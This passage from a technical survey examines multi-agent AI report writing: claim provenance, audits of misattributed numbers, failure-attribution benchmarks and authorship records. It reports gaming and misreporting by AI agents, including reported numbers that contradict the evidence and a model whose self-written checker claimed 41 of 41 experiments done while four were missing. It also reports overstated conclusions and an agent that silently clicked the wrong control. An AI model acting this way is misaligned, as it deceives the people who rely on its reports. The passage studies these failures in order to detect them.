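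The explanation fits Wan and Chen's results, in which a structured record helped most with one of the two models. One drawback is that the shared record grows with every agent's work. On a computer that allowed a context of only 4,096 tokens, the six-agent system failed to finish any of 30 runs, usually running out of room by the third or fourth agent. The healthcare assessment had 128,000 tokens available.

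### Parallel section writers compared with one writer

Developers disagree about whether writing sections in parallel makes reports more coherent. LangChain abandoned the approach, but *LiRA* (2025), a system for literature reviews, has separate agents write the subsections in parallel. Its stated reason is that writing everything in one pass risks shallow coverage and poorly connected sections. In *AgentDisCo* (2026), one writer produces the chapters in order and reads the earlier ones before continuing.

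Controlled comparisons of parallel and single-agent writing are hard to find. One of the closest is in the *LongCat-DeepResearch Technical Report*. The LongCat team gave the same plan either to parallel section writers or to a single agent that researched and wrote the whole report. They also scored the parallel drafts before any editing.

| | DeepResearchBench II | ResearchRubrics |
|---|---|---|
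| Parallel section writers, then editors | 48.7 | 79.1 |
| The same drafts before editing | 48.6 | 78.0 |
| One agent for the whole report | 45.6 | 78.5 |

Parallel writing scored higher on the first benchmark, and the results on the second are close. But both benchmarks mainly reward including required facts and analysis, and neither counts contradictions. The arrangements also used different amounts of computing, and the team graded each report only once. Nor does the experiment test LangChain's design, in which many agents research and one writes, because the single agent did all of its own research.

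The team also measured readability in a separate test of up to three rounds of editing. A model compared each edited report with its unedited draft, on a scale where 50 means no preference. After three rounds, the edited reports averaged 54. They scored about 63 on ResearchRubrics but about 45 on DeepResearchBench II, where the model preferred the drafts. Editing did remove some real contradictions. In one report, a table described a study of 3,348 people in the "Arab Region", while the text described 280 students and 50 teaching staff in Jordan. The editor corrected the table to match the text.

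Ma and colleagues measured contradictions in reports, but without a controlled comparison. Their agent writes sections in order, and for each new section it receives the titles, summaries and structure of the earlier ones. Running on Claude Sonnet 4.5, it scored 76.2 out of 100 for consistency, while the same model in an ordinary chat product with search scored 84.0. Ma and colleagues suggest that longer and more detailed reports are harder to keep consistent. This could explain the whole gap, because their score depends on the total number of contradictions in a report, not the number relative to the report's length.

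### Repetition and changing terms

Parallel writers can repeat one another even when each has good reason to include the material. In a LongCat report on managing investments, two sections described the same 1992 finding by economists Eugene Fama and Kenneth French. One used it as evidence against an older theory of share returns, and the other as the reason for a newer theory. The Global Editor decided that the second section should cover the finding in full, and that the first should mention it briefly and refer readers to "S1.5" for the details. The final report kept that reference, but the heading it pointed to no longer had a number, so readers couldn't easily follow it.

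CogGen's reviewer found a similar overlap in a report on energy sources. An early section ranked the sources by emissions, and the last chapter ranked them again in its conclusions. The planner assigned the detailed data to the early section and the overall ranking to the last chapter. Tian and colleagues examined every case in which a finished draft led the system to reorganise its outline and found no case where this made the report worse, though they had no outside readers check this.

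These examples don't establish how often repetition occurs. Ma and colleagues combine conciseness, consistent style, organisation and clarity in a general score for writing quality. Their agent scored 69.9 and the chat product 69.4, but a report could lose points for repetition and regain them for clarity. ConStory-Bench counts a changed name as one of its 19 error types, which would cover a report that calls the same place "the north depot" in one section and "Depot 2" in another. It has no category for repetition. Neither study gives separate figures for repetition or changing terms that could be used to compare parallel writers with a single writer.

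Repetition can also cause contradictions later. If four sections each state the size of the fleet and the city then corrects it, an editor has to find and change all four, or the report will contradict itself. The editor has only one number to correct if one section states the figure and the others refer to that section.

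## Claims in finished reports that no agent can support

A report can use the same figure throughout and still make a claim that no agent could defend. An editing agent can find contradictions by comparing passages, but to find an unsupported claim it has to compare the text with the evidence, which it often doesn't have.

### How a claim loses its owner

Suppose the city's longest route requires a bus to cover 200 km a day, even in winter. A finding about winter range might reach the final report in four steps:

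| Step | Text |
|---|---|
| Researcher's note | In one trial, 12 buses with diesel heaters lost 30% of their range at −5 °C. |
| Summary for the lead | Electric buses lost 30% of their range in cold weather. |
| Section writer's draft | Cold weather reduces the range of electric buses by 30%. |
| Editor's revision | With a range of 300 km, the buses will cover 210 km on the coldest days, enough for the longest route. |

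Each step looks reasonable. Summaries have to be short, the writer's sentence is a natural reading of the summary, and the editor's arithmetic is correct (300 × 0.7 = 210). But the buses could easily fall short of 200 km, because the city plans to buy ones with electric heaters, which drain the battery, and its coldest days are well below −5 °C.

The final sentence is an unowned claim. The researcher who knew about the diesel heaters never saw the sentence, and the 300 km figure came from a different subagent. The editor who wrote the sentence had read only the draft. Both figures have real sources, so someone who checked only that the citations exist would find nothing wrong.

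*From Agent Traces to Trust* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), a survey of 71 works on recording what agents do, distinguishes derivation from support. A claim derives from a source if an agent produced it by transforming that source's content. The source supports the claim only if it gives good reason to believe the claim. The 210 km figure derives from the trial through an unbroken chain of rewriting, but the trial doesn't support it. A complete log could establish the derivation, but someone would still have to compare the final sentence with the trial to judge whether the trial supports it.

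### Statements that combine several findings

Research systems may be least reliable at the editor's step, which combines separate findings into one conclusion. *Kosmos* (Mitchener, Yiu and colleagues, 2025) describes a system that divides scientific research among about 200 agent runs, made up on average of 166 data analyses and 36 literature searches. After each round, the system adds summaries of the results to a shared record, which it uses to plan the next round and finally to write three or four reports. Every statement in the reports cites either a paper or the code for an analysis.

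The researchers took 102 statements from three reports and had scientists judge them without seeing the cited code or papers.

| Type of statement | Judged accurate |
|---|---|
| Result of a data analysis | 85.5% |
| Finding from the literature | 82.1% |
| Interpretation that combines or explains findings | 57.9% |
| All statements | 79.4% |

Interpretations were accurate much less often, but there were few of them. The percentages correspond to 11 accurate interpretations out of 19, so the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 36% to 77%.

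The scientists checked the other findings by repeating the data analyses and searching the literature, but they judged an interpretation only by whether it followed from a summary of the report, which they were told to assume was correct. A scientist using that test might well have approved the 210 km, because it follows from the two figures in the draft. The 57.9% could therefore be too high.

In one rejected interpretation, Kosmos concluded that the brains of cooled mice were remodelling their membranes to adapt to the cold. Its evidence was the share of a certain type of fat in the membranes, which was 31.0% in cooled mice, 30.0% in mice that the experimenters kept warm, and 30.6% in untreated mice. The scientist objected that the difference might be too small to matter, and that the untreated mice fell between the other two groups. Mitchener and colleagues acknowledge that Kosmos tends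 to make excessively strong claims. They didn't compare it with a single agent, so dividing the research among agents may not be the cause.

### Real numbers attached to the wrong quantity

Agents working alone also make claims that their evidence doesn't support. In *Into the Unknown* (Lee, Kim and colleagues, 2026), nine agents each wrote follow-ups to 15 scientific papers. One agent was responsible for each submission, and the researchers relaunched it in the same workspace up to five times if its work was unfinished. GPT-6 Astra, acting as judge, failed 114 of the 135 submissions on research integrity. In 85 of them, reported numbers contradicted the recorded evidence.

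In *Beyond fabrication* (October 2026), Alfaqeeh, Horani and colleagues report an audit of whether agents had invented such numbers or taken them from the wrong place.

#### How the audit matched numbers to results

The researchers wrote a program that extracts numbers from a paper and looks for them in the agent's result files. It ignores the agent's prose and code, because a number can appear there without coming from an experiment. A result matches if it rounds to the number in the paper.

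The program then compares the words around the number in the paper, *C*, with the labels attached to the matching result, *E*:

score = |*C* ∩ *E*| / (√|*C* ∪ *E*| × √|*C*|).

Suppose the sentence in the paper has eight relevant words, the result's labels have five, and they share three. Together they contain ten different words, so the score is 3/(√10 × √8) ≈ 0.34.

To rule out coincidences, the program repeats the search with ten slightly different numbers. For 0.4583, these decoys range from 0.4573 to 0.4593. The program certifies the original number only if it scores at least 0.12 and higher than every decoy. In one paper, the program certified an entropy of 0.8749 because the result file contained 0.87487 under a matching label. It didn't certify another paper's result of 0.1000. That value appeared 24 times in the agent's files, but the best match was a configuration setting.

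#### What the human labels showed

Two of the researchers labelled numbers from 18 submissions without seeing the program's verdicts. The second labelled only 48 of the numbers, and on those the two had a Cohen's kappa of 0.89. It was 0.75 before the first annotator corrected four labels that broke the written rules.

| Label | Numbers |
|---|---|
| Traceable to the right result | 158 |
| Real value from the wrong source | 47 |
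| Not found in the agent's files | 6 |
| Not a result, such as a setting | 45 |

Of the 53 unsupported numbers, 47 (89%) were real values from the wrong experiment, measure or run. The share is 81% after weighting the sample to represent all the numbers in the papers. The other six weren't necessarily invented, since an agent may have calculated a value without saving it or quoted it from earlier literature.

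The program's approval is fairly reliable. Of the 85 labelled numbers it certified, 78 (92%) were traceable. But it certified only about 23% of all numbers in the papers the researchers set aside for the final test. Of the 31 labelled numbers it didn't certify in those papers, 19 were traceable, so treating every uncertified number as false would usually be a mistake.

#### Why these errors are hard to catch

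A misattributed number is usually plausible and recorded in a real result file, which the agent could show a reviewer who asked for the source. One agent credited its new method with a fidelity (a measure of accuracy) of 0.9992, which was the baseline method's score. Another reported the result of a single run as an average over three runs.

Searching for the value therefore isn't enough, because a plain search accepted between 87% and 95% of the unsupported numbers. Alfaqeeh and colleagues gave Claude Opus 5.5 the annotators' instructions, the passage from the paper and the three best matches. It did better than the search but still accepted 19 of the 47 misattributed numbers. It accepted none of the six that the annotators couldn't find. Six is a small sample, but the difference makes sense because none of the results the model was given matched those numbers.

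Invented numbers can also pass a plain search, because the files contain so many values. About 88% of decoys matched a value in the files. Requiring similar surrounding words reduced this to 19%, and comparing each number with its neighbours reduced it to 1.3%. Requiring similar surrounding words also helped against misattribution, raising the share of accepted numbers that were traceable from 77% to 92%. The comparison with decoys didn't raise that share further. The program still wrongly certified 7 of the 53 unsupported numbers. Combining it with the model worked better, and 51 of the 52 numbers that both accepted were traceable.

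The results come from one benchmark, and the integrity failure rate depends on the judge. On a sample of 30 submissions, the original judge passed six and a second judge passed 12. Spot checks may also miss much of the problem. The original judge checked only two or three aspects of number traceability per paper. Claude Opus 5.5's papers did well on those checks, but the program certified only 14% of their numbers, compared with 63% for GPT-5.6 Sol, although the files contained nearly all the values. The researchers suspect that the agent reported its headline numbers correctly and was less careful with the rest, but they haven't tested this.

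One proposed remedy is to insert numbers directly from result files instead of retyping them. This should help even more when several instances handle the same number, although an agent could still insert the wrong entry.

### Keeping evidence attached to each claim

Claim-level provenance is a way to record the evidence for each claim separately. For a jointly written report, the procedure would be:

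1. **Split the text into single claims.** The editor's sentence contains at least three: the buses have a range of 300 km, they will cover 210 km on the coldest days, and this is enough for the longest route.
2. **Link each claim to its source.** An agent copies the supporting words exactly, and a program finds them in the source and records their position. A calculated claim needs links to the claims it uses.
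3. **Record a status and an owner.** The status might be "supported", "disputed" or "unchecked". The owner is the instance that has to check the claim and answer questions about it.
4. **Recheck after editing.** If an editor changes a claim, it becomes unchecked again, along with every claim calculated from it. Otherwise an old citation can remain attached to a new assertion.

For the bus report, the second step would place "12 buses with diesel heaters" beside the writer's general statement about cold weather, so a reviewer could see the difference without searching the execution trace. The 210 km figure would have no quotation beside it, and someone would have to take responsibility for the calculation.

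Rechecking works only if the check doesn't rely on the same mistake. In one of Lee and colleagues' examples, Claude Fable 5 planned a set of experiments but omitted four from the program that launched them. The model then wrote a checker that took its list from that program, so the checker reported that 41 of 41 were complete. Comparing the results with the original plan would have revealed the four missing experiments.

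#### A test on news summaries

*Attributable by Construction* (Guan, 2026) tests a system called CAMS that implements most of this procedure but doesn't assign owners. It extracts claims and exact quotations from several news articles, merges claims that state the same fact, and chooses which to include. A model then writes the summary from those claims and ends every sentence with their identifiers. Another model checks each sentence, and each separate fact in it, against the quotations. CAMS tries to repair a failed sentence up to twice, then deletes it. The same model extracts the claims and writes the summary, so there are no parallel writers.

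Guan compared CAMS with a model that cites whole passages and with Attribute First, an earlier method that selects short spans of source text before writing. Three annotators each judged 255 claims per system, seeing only the text the system cited.

| | Whole passages | Attribute First | CAMS |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claims fully supported by the cited text | 68% | 82% | 89% |
| Average time to check a claim | 31 s | 14 s | 9 s |

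Most of the time saved comes from shorter citations, since Attribute First already reduces the time to 14 seconds. Separating and merging claims helps more clearly when the evidence is spread across several articles. In these cases, CAMS found 64% of the relevant sources, compared with 38% for Attribute First. Without merging, CAMS found only 31%.

Guan also tried adding the citations after the model had written the summary. The citations were almost as accurate, but 11% of sentences had no citation that met the required standard. When the model writes from identified claims, every sentence has a source a reader can look up.

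That source may still not support the sentence. About 10% of the extracted claims didn't follow from their own quotations, or 6% after filtering. In 12%, the model introduced an error, such as a wrong name or date, when it added context so the claim would make sense on its own. The program also matched 4% of quotations to the wrong occurrence of the same words.

CAMS costs about eight times as much as a single model call and takes 65 seconds longer per summary. It saves a reader 22 seconds per claim compared with whole-passage citations, so it saves time overall if the reader checks at least three claims (65/22 ≈ 3). The tests used only English news, where most sentences restate a source. The 210 km figure in the bus report appears in no source, so a quotation alone couldn't support it.

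#### A test on several specialised agents

In *ProvenanceTrace*, Saxena, Sarmah and Pasquali (2026) study a case closer to a report divided among agents. In their financial system, a lead coordinates eight agents that search, summarise, extract facts, analyse them and give investment advice. They propose giving every claim a status, linked evidence and an owner. In 840 runs, their system checked 23,093 claims and found 12.6% unsupported, or about three or four per run.

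This was an early feasibility test. A language model judged the claims, with no human labels to measure its errors and no other method for comparison. The evidence also included the agents' own logs and outputs, so a claim could count as supported because another agent had already made it. For example, the section writer's draft could support the editor's calculation. The true share of unsupported claims may therefore be higher than the test found.

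### Limits of provenance records

Wang and colleagues distinguish between what a system logs automatically, what somebody infers afterwards, and what an agent declares about its own work. A citation written by an agent is a declaration, which they consider the weakest evidence. More detailed logging wouldn't solve this, because a log can record that an agent opened a document, but someone always has to judge whether the document supports a claim.

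None of the 25 entries in the survey's benchmark catalogue tests the whole chain from source to final claim, including tools, memory and messages between agents. The survey also found far fewer works on provenance in multi-agent systems than on tools or memory. Its search followed citations from 15 starting works, so it may have missed some relevant works.

There is also no agreed way to measure whether a provenance record is accurate. If an agent read a passage but didn't need it to make a claim, two careful annotators could disagree about whether the passage was a source for that claim. Scoring a system against only one annotator's record would therefore count some reasonable answers as errors.

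Finally, the descriptions of the reviewed recording systems don't mention safeguards that would reveal later changes to a trace. If the city asked a supplier to prove where the 210 km figure came from, it would have to trust that the supplier hadn't altered the record.

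## Finding which agent caused a failure

Even a complete record of which agent produced each figure does not show which mistake made the run fail. Most researchers define the search for that mistake, called failure attribution, narrowly as naming one agent and one step from the execution trace of a single failed run. The step must be the earliest at which a correction would have prevented the failure.

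### The decisive error

Liao, Zhai and colleagues (2026), in *Error-Propagation Modeling for Failure Attribution in LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems*, write this as a formula. Let τ(*i*) be the run that would have followed if the agent acting at step *i* had acted correctly and the later steps had unfolded from there. Step *i* is a decisive error if τ(*i*) succeeds. The step to find is

*i*\* = min{*i* : τ(*i*) succeeds},

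and the responsible agent is the one that acted at step *i*\*.

This definition is counterfactual, because it depends on a run that never happened, and it leaves room for interpretation. If any correction is allowed, the first step will almost always be decisive, since the lead could have opened with instructions that prevented every later mistake. Liao and colleagues therefore consider only a minimal repair of each step. The same repair might also save the run on one attempt and not on the next, because models' output is random.

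Researchers report agent accuracy, the share of failed runs in which a method identifies the right agent, and step accuracy, the share in which it identifies the exact step. If the lead sends messages at steps 1, 6 and 11 and makes the decisive error at step 6, the answer "the lead, at step 11" has the right agent but the wrong step. A developer usually needs the step, because a lead may write dozens of messages in one run.

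### Who&When

The first benchmark for this task, Who&When (2025), contains 184 failed runs on questions that require web searches and other tools. Of these, 126 come from CaptainAgent, which assembles a new team of agents for each task. The other 58 are much longer and come from Magentic-One, in which a lead agent called the Orchestrator directs a fixed set of specialists. Several experts labelled the runs and settled their differences by discussion. *DoVer* (Ma, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) reports that the experts were unsure of 15% to 30% of their labels and at first disagreed on about 20%.

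The benchmark's creators tried three ways of prompting a model. In the first, the model reads the whole trace and gives an answer. In the second, it reads one step at a time and stops at the first step it considers decisive. The third is a binary search, in which the model decides which half of the trace contains the error, then which half of that half, until one step is left. Liao and colleagues compiled these scores for methods that don't see the correct answer to the task:

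| Agent accuracy / step accuracy | Magentic-One runs | CaptainAgent runs |
|---|---|---|
| Random guess | 12.0% / 4.2% | 29.1% / 19.1% |
| Whole trace | 48.3% / 5.2% | 59.5% / 15.9% |
| Step by step | 34.3% / 6.9% | 28.3% / 17.8% |
| Binary search | 36.2% / 6.9% | 30.1% / 16.6% |
| EMFA (October 2026) | 74.1% / 32.8% | 66.7% / 50.0% |

On the shorter CaptainAgent runs, all three prompts found the right step less often than a random guess would.

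### The best results of 2026

EMFA is Liao and colleagues' own method, and they ran it on GPT-4o. It finds the step where the failure became visible and traces backwards through the information that led to it. It also looks for loops in which agents keep repeating something that doesn't work. This leaves at most four candidates, and the model judges, without rerunning anything, whether a minimal repair of each would have prevented the failure. If several repairs seem sufficient, preset rules decide between them, for instance between the agent that wrote a bad plan and the one that carried it out. Some of EMFA's advantage may therefore come from rules that happen to match the annotators' habits.

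Newer models do about as well as EMFA with prompting alone. Zheng, Wu and colleagues (2026) tested several in *A Mechanistic Study of Automated Failure Attribution in LLM-based Agentic Systems*. GPT-5.6 Terra found the right step in 52.4% of CaptainAgent runs, and Claude Opus 4.8 did so in 39.3% of Magentic-One runs. Claude Opus 5 named the right agent in 82.1% of Magentic-One runs. All three scores are above EMFA's, but they correspond to only 63 CaptainAgent runs and 28 Magentic-One runs, so the differences could easily be chance.

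Some trained methods have higher reported accuracy on other tests. *ASCon*, by Jiang, Ran and colleagues (2026), is a network that represents each step in the context of the steps before and after it and the agent that took it. It reached 81.0% agent accuracy and 63.3% step accuracy on TracerTraj, a collection of failed runs that *AgenTracer* introduced. A program produced the TracerTraj labels by replaying runs with corrections and injecting faults. Similarly, *Who&When Pro* contains 12,326 failures, each made by replaying a successful run up to some point and then introducing one error.

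Injection gives researchers many labels they can be sure of, but it also guarantees that each failure has one known origin, which makes the problem simpler than in ordinary runs. The 63.3% therefore can't be compared with scores on Who&When.

### What fuller traces change

The traces in the Who&When benchmark record what each agent wrote but not everything it had read. This makes it hard to tell whether a subagent reasoned badly or never received a fact it needed. *Seeing the Whole Elephant* (Chen, Wang and colleagues, 2026) estimates that a developer couldn't reliably attribute at least 21% of the benchmark's failures from these traces.

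Their own benchmark, TraceElephant, has 220 failed runs with the full input to every step, the agents' settings and a working copy of the system. Some of the runs come from SWE-agent, a single coding agent whose planning and tool-using parts count as separate components. Chen and colleagues gave GPT-4o tools for looking through the trace, along with the correct answer to the task, and then removed parts of the record:

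| What the trace contains | Agent accuracy | Step accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Everything | 66% | 30% |
| No settings or system design | 57% | 23% |
| No inputs | 56% | 19% |
| Outputs only | 54% | 17% |

Chen and colleagues describe the 13-percentage-point difference in step accuracy between the first and last rows as a 76% improvement. The inputs matter most for finding the step. Rerunning the system from a suspected step and checking the next three steps raised step accuracy further, from 30.3% to 33.3%.

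Even with full traces, early mistakes were hard to find. In Magentic-One runs, step accuracy was 8% when the labelled step fell in the first third of the run and 52% when it fell in the last third. Most of Magentic-One's decisive errors were early. A bad plan may cause no visible trouble until much later, after the agents have produced many other suspicious steps.

### Disagreement about the culprit

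*Rethinking Failure Attribution in Multi-Agent Systems* (Kim et al., 2026) questions whether each failure has a single decisive error. In the study, three experts independently read 289 traces and marked every step they thought had contributed to the failure. Of the steps that at least one expert marked, all three marked 16.2%, two marked 27.8%, and only one marked 56.1%. Some disagreements came from different ideas of how the agents should have approached the task. In one example, the agents write code first, which one analyst accepts and another sees as an error because they expect a web search first.

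In and colleagues keep the disagreement in their benchmark, MP-Bench, by ranking steps according to how many experts marked them. They run a model three times and rank its answers in the same way. The step that the model ranks in place *k* then earns

*g*/log₂(*k* + 1),

where *g* is larger if more experts marked that step. The score is the total for the top five steps, divided by the highest total possible. Claude Sonnet 4.5 scored 0.58 on Magentic-One runs and 0.80 on CaptainAgent runs, compared with 0.24 and 0.42 for random rankings. Combining models from different companies usually worked better than running one model several times.

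The MP-Bench scores show that models can produce a useful shortlist of steps, but they don't establish In and colleagues' conclusion that models had seemed bad at attribution mainly because earlier benchmarks allowed only one answer. MP-Bench gives credit for a partly correct list, which is easier to produce than the exact decisive step. The experts could also mark as many steps as they liked, so a step that only one of the three marked might be a minor slip, or a real error that the other two missed.

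Ma and colleagues provide more direct evidence that the labels are part of the problem. They reviewed 29 Who&When runs and considered the label uncertain in 14, some for more than one reason. In nine, the agents had made several separate attempts at the task, each with its own mistake. In seven, the reviewers saw no clear error at the labelled step. In five, the fault lay between two agents. For example, the Orchestrator told a browsing agent to click a control that didn't exist, and the browsing agent clicked an unrelated one without reporting the problem. GPT-5 found the labelled step in 53% of the 15 clear cases and 7% of the uncertain ones, though both samples are small.

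### Do models know more than they answer?

Zheng and colleagues looked for the decisive step inside the models. They ran each trace through a small open-weight model and saved its activations, the numbers it computes internally, at the end of every step. They then trained a linear probe, which gives each step a score

*s*(*x*) = *w* · *x* + *b*,

where *x* is the list of activations and training sets the weights *w* and the constant *b* so that labelled errors score highly. The probe's answer is the step with the highest score.

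The probes did much better than prompts. On CaptainAgent runs, the best prompt for Qwen 7B (seven billion parameters) found the right step 14.3% of the time, while the probe found it 47.6% of the time. On Magentic-One runs, the figures were 7.1% and 28.6%. Zheng and colleagues call this difference a "knows-but-won't-say" gap.

They also tried to bring the hidden information into the model's answers. Attention heads are the parts of a model that determine which earlier text it draws on. The researchers identified heads that tended to focus on the mistaken step and used them to vote on which step was mistaken. They then strengthened the signal from the step with the most votes in the heads that produce the answer. This "grafting" raised Qwen 7B's step accuracy on CaptainAgent runs to 30.2%.

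"Knows" may be too strong, because the probe was trained on labelled runs from the same benchmark and the prompted model was not. The probe could have partly learned which kinds of steps annotators usually blame, such as early plans, without detecting what went wrong in a particular run. The gap also matters less for stronger models, since GPT-5.6 Terra with a plain prompt did slightly better than any of the probes on the same kind of run.

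### Testing an attribution by rerunning the system

Most of these methods never test whether a correction would have worked. The judge in *Who Broke the System?* (2026), for instance, only estimates this from the log, whereas Ma and colleagues' system, DoVer, makes the correction.

DoVer first splits a trace wherever the agents made a new plan, so that each part contains one attempt at the task. For each attempt, a model proposes which step went wrong and why. DoVer turns that hypothesis into an edit to either the lead's plan or an instruction the lead sent to a subagent. It then restores the system to its state just before that step, makes the edit and lets the agents continue. It does this three times for each hypothesis.

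A hypothesis counts as validated if at least two of the three reruns succeed. It counts as refuted if the agents carry out the edit in at least two reruns but make little or no progress. When the agents don't follow the edit, the result is usually inconclusive.

Ma and colleagues tested DoVer on new failures they collected from Magentic-One, including many on the Who&When questions.

| Outcome of each hypothesis | Who&When questions from GAIA (99) | Easier GAIA questions (63) |
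|---|---|---|
| Validated | 16 | 22 |
| Partly validated | 5 | 8 |
| Refuted | 21 | 15 |
| Inconclusive | 57 | 18 |

In one refuted hypothesis, about a question on a train's arrival time, the model blamed the browsing agent for not finding a data file. The agent had already opened that file in the original run, and when DoVer told it to open the file again, the reruns still failed. Someone who read only the model's explanation might have believed it.

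The inconclusive cases also helped the researchers improve the agents. In one, DoVer told the browsing agent to jump to the bottom of an article, but the agent had no tool for that and scrolled down only one page. The researchers added the tool and improved the handling of PDF files. DoVer could then repair three of the inconclusive cases.

A successful rerun shows that the edit was enough to rescue the run, but not that the edited step caused the failure. A more detailed instruction can help an agent get past a problem that began elsewhere, and the run might even have succeeded on a second attempt with no edit. Ma and colleagues compared DoVer with two methods that try to improve the answer at the end of the run, and those two methods rescued none of 26 failures. That comparison doesn't show how often an unedited rerun from the same step would have succeeded.

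The restored system may also differ from the original. Pakhomov and Nijkamp (2026), in *Attributing Agent Failures to Their History Needs an Executed Counterfactual*, argue that researchers should measure this difference before they draw conclusions from a rerun. They saved 24 states of a simulated system whose tools sometimes failed at random, and restored five copies of each. The copies always agreed with one another, but they departed from the original run in 9 of the 24 states when tools failed 5% of the time, and in 20 when tools failed 20% of the time. The saved states had left out the system's place in its sequence of random numbers, and restoring it removed every difference. The test shows that repeated reruns can agree with one another without matching the original. It doesn't show that bad replays have misled anyone, because the final results were the same in all cases and no language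 model took part.

### The missing unit

Suppose the city's route sheet gives its longest daily route as 125 miles, or about 201 km. The bus report then goes wrong in three steps:

| Agent | What it does | What would have prevented the error |
|---|---|---|
| Lead | Asks for a bus with "a range of at least 125" | Writing "125 miles" |
| Subagent | Assumes kilometres and picks a bus with a range of 160 km | Asking which unit the lead meant |
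| Reviewer | Sees that 160 is more than 125 and approves the choice | Comparing the requirement with the route sheet |

The bus runs out of charge about 40 km short. Any one of the corrections in the last column would have prevented this failure, so all three steps are decisive errors as defined above.

Who&When's rule selects the earliest one, which assigns the failure to the lead. TraceElephant instead selects the earliest step at which failure becomes inevitable, and it counts a mistake as recoverable as long as a later agent has the job of catching it. If the reviewer was supposed to check requirements against their source, TraceElephant's label would go to the reviewer. If the reviewer's only job was to compare the bus with the brief, the label would go to the subagent, or to the lead if the subagent had no way to ask.

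Rerunning the system wouldn't show which agent caused the failure, because correcting either the lead's or the reviewer's mistake would prevent it. The brief had no unit, and adding one would have prevented the error. Those are facts about the run, but blaming the lead rather than the reviewer is partly a convention, so a benchmark that accepts only one of them will mark a reasonable answer wrong.

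Attributing a failure to the earliest error shows a developer where the trouble started, while attributing it to the last missed chance to catch that error shows which safeguard failed.

### Debugging, reassignment and disputes

A developer who is debugging can fix both agents, by making the lead state a unit with every number and having the reviewer check requirements against their source. A method that finds the right step only half the time can still help, because the developer can inspect its suggestions and test a repair. Each of In and colleagues' experts took about 31 minutes to read a Magentic-One trace, so even an imperfect shortlist could save a lot of work. The same researchers recommend collecting several answers, preferably from different companies' models.

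Attribution can also help a lead decide which agent should redo part of the work during a run. The subagent is probably best placed to find another bus, even if the lead caused the problem by leaving out the unit. A wrong guess wastes some time and tokens, but the lead can try again.

In a dispute over blame, however, the parties may favour different rules. If one company supplied the lead and another supplied the reviewer, the first would prefer Chen and colleagues' rule and the second would prefer Who&When's, and both could cite a published definition. The attribution may also be wrong. On Magentic-One runs in Who&When, even the best result above misses the labelled step about 60% of the time, and an average over many runs is weak evidence of whether the attribution in the disputed run is right. The trace could prove that the brief contained no unit, but whether the reviewer should have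 noticed depends on what its supplier had agreed to check.

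## Finding which agent wrote a passage

Authorship is easier to establish than fault, because some instance produced each passage at a definite point in the run. If the surrounding program recorded at the time which instance wrote each passage, an auditor can look it up. Otherwise the auditor has only the text, and it is hard to tell from that which instance wrote it, because copies of one model write similarly.

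### Records in version control

Git saves each set of changes as a commit with an author, a date and a message. Its "blame" command shows which commit last changed each line of a file.

Git takes the author's name for each commit from the settings of the computer it runs on, so an agent on a developer's machine may commit its work under the developer's name. This happened in the project described in *Long-horizon autoformalization of a core theorem underlying MIP\* = RE* (Lu, Deng and colleagues, 2026), in which agents wrote 126,367 lines of computer-checked proof. Agents made all 2,778 commits, but 2,314 of them (83.3%) list a human account as the author. Only 788 (28.4%) have any sign of an agent, either an agent's own account or a line naming it as co-author. The team gave the agents separate identities only in the later stages.

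Missing authorship labels are hard to reconstruct. Horikawa, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Agent or Human?*, removed the agents' signatures from 7.8 million commits and trained detectors to separate agents' work from people's. The best precision was 0.332, so about two in three flagged commits had a human label. Some of those may be agents' unsigned work, in which case the true precision would be higher. But the detector relied mostly on the size of the change and the length of the message (typically 73 words for Claude Code and 10 for people), which would not help much to tell one Claude Code instance from another. Horikawa and colleagues conclude that developers of coding agents should record authorship when the agent commits.

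### What a useful record contains

GitHub's coding agent, Copilot, already does this. According to GitHub's *Trace any Copilot coding agent commit to its session logs* (2026), each commit names Copilot as author and the person who assigned the task as co-author, and links to the full session log. Copilot also signs its commits cryptographically, which shows that it made them and that nobody has altered them since. *Documenting AI-generated code commits* (2026) proposes adding the model version and the prompts to the commit message. For a subagent, the prompt would be its brief. If a subagent planned for 380 buses because its brief said "buses on the road", an auditor would need the brief to see where the number came from.

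One commit can contain lines from several instances. Cursor's *Agent Trace* (2026), a draft standard, therefore links each range of lines to the conversation that produced it, a model version and, optionally, the prompt. To look up a line, an auditor uses blame to find the commit that last changed it, then finds the range containing the line in that commit's record.

These links can break when a lead combines several subagents' commits into one. Cursor leaves that problem to the developers of individual tools. Git AI, a free extension to Git, has agents report after every edit which lines they wrote. It stores this information in a note attached to the commit and rewrites the note when someone combines or reorders commits. It still doesn't cover some operations, including Git's command for renaming files.

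A log can also identify the agent that acted but not the one that asked it to. In an example from *Auditable Agents* (Nian, Yuan and colleagues, 2026), the log records that agent B requested sensitive data from an outside service but not that agent A had delegated the task. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) assigns the job of keeping such records consistent across agents to the operator of the software that coordinates them.

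*Auditable Agents* also ranks logs by how well they resist tampering. The weakest logs have no protection, and the next level prevents anyone from deleting or reordering entries. The third level is a hash chain, in which each entry contains a fingerprint calculated from the previous one, so changing an entry breaks the chain. The strongest logs add digital signatures, which an outsider can verify without trusting the original system. In a test, checking each action before it ran and keeping a tamper-evident record added a median of 8.3 milliseconds, so speed is a poor reason to omit these safeguards.

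### What line-by-line history misses

According to Git's manual, blame doesn't show deleted lines. If an editor deletes the line "This count includes 32 reserve buses", the blame report for the final text will have no trace of it. Blame is also imprecise for prose, because writers often store a whole paragraph as one line. An editor who corrects a comma is then listed as the author of the entire paragraph.

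Even a perfect record of which instance wrote each word would not show when one instance wrote down another's idea. *Semantic Cooperative Games for Contribution Attribution in LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems* (Jiang, Zhu and Zhu, 2026) addresses this by having a model work backwards through the execution trace from the final answer. At each step, the model identifies whether an agent introduced a piece of information, kept it, or derived it from earlier pieces.

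In Jiang, Zhu and Zhu's example, agent B finds the key evidence and agent E turns it into the answer. Three other agents collect background, reword the evidence and write a longer summary, but the answer uses none of this. Blame would give E all the credit. Their method finds that the answer needed both B and E, and gives each half the credit.

The calculation uses the Shapley value, a rule from game theory for dividing a joint result. Suppose another agent, F, had independently found the same evidence, so that E needed only one of the two. Write 1 for an agent that is present and 0 for one that is absent. The answer's value is then

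*E*(*B* + *F* − *BF*) = *EB* + *EF* − *EBF*.

The agents in each term share it equally. E gets 1/2 + 1/2 − 1/3 = 2/3, while B and F get 1/2 − 1/3 = 1/6 each.

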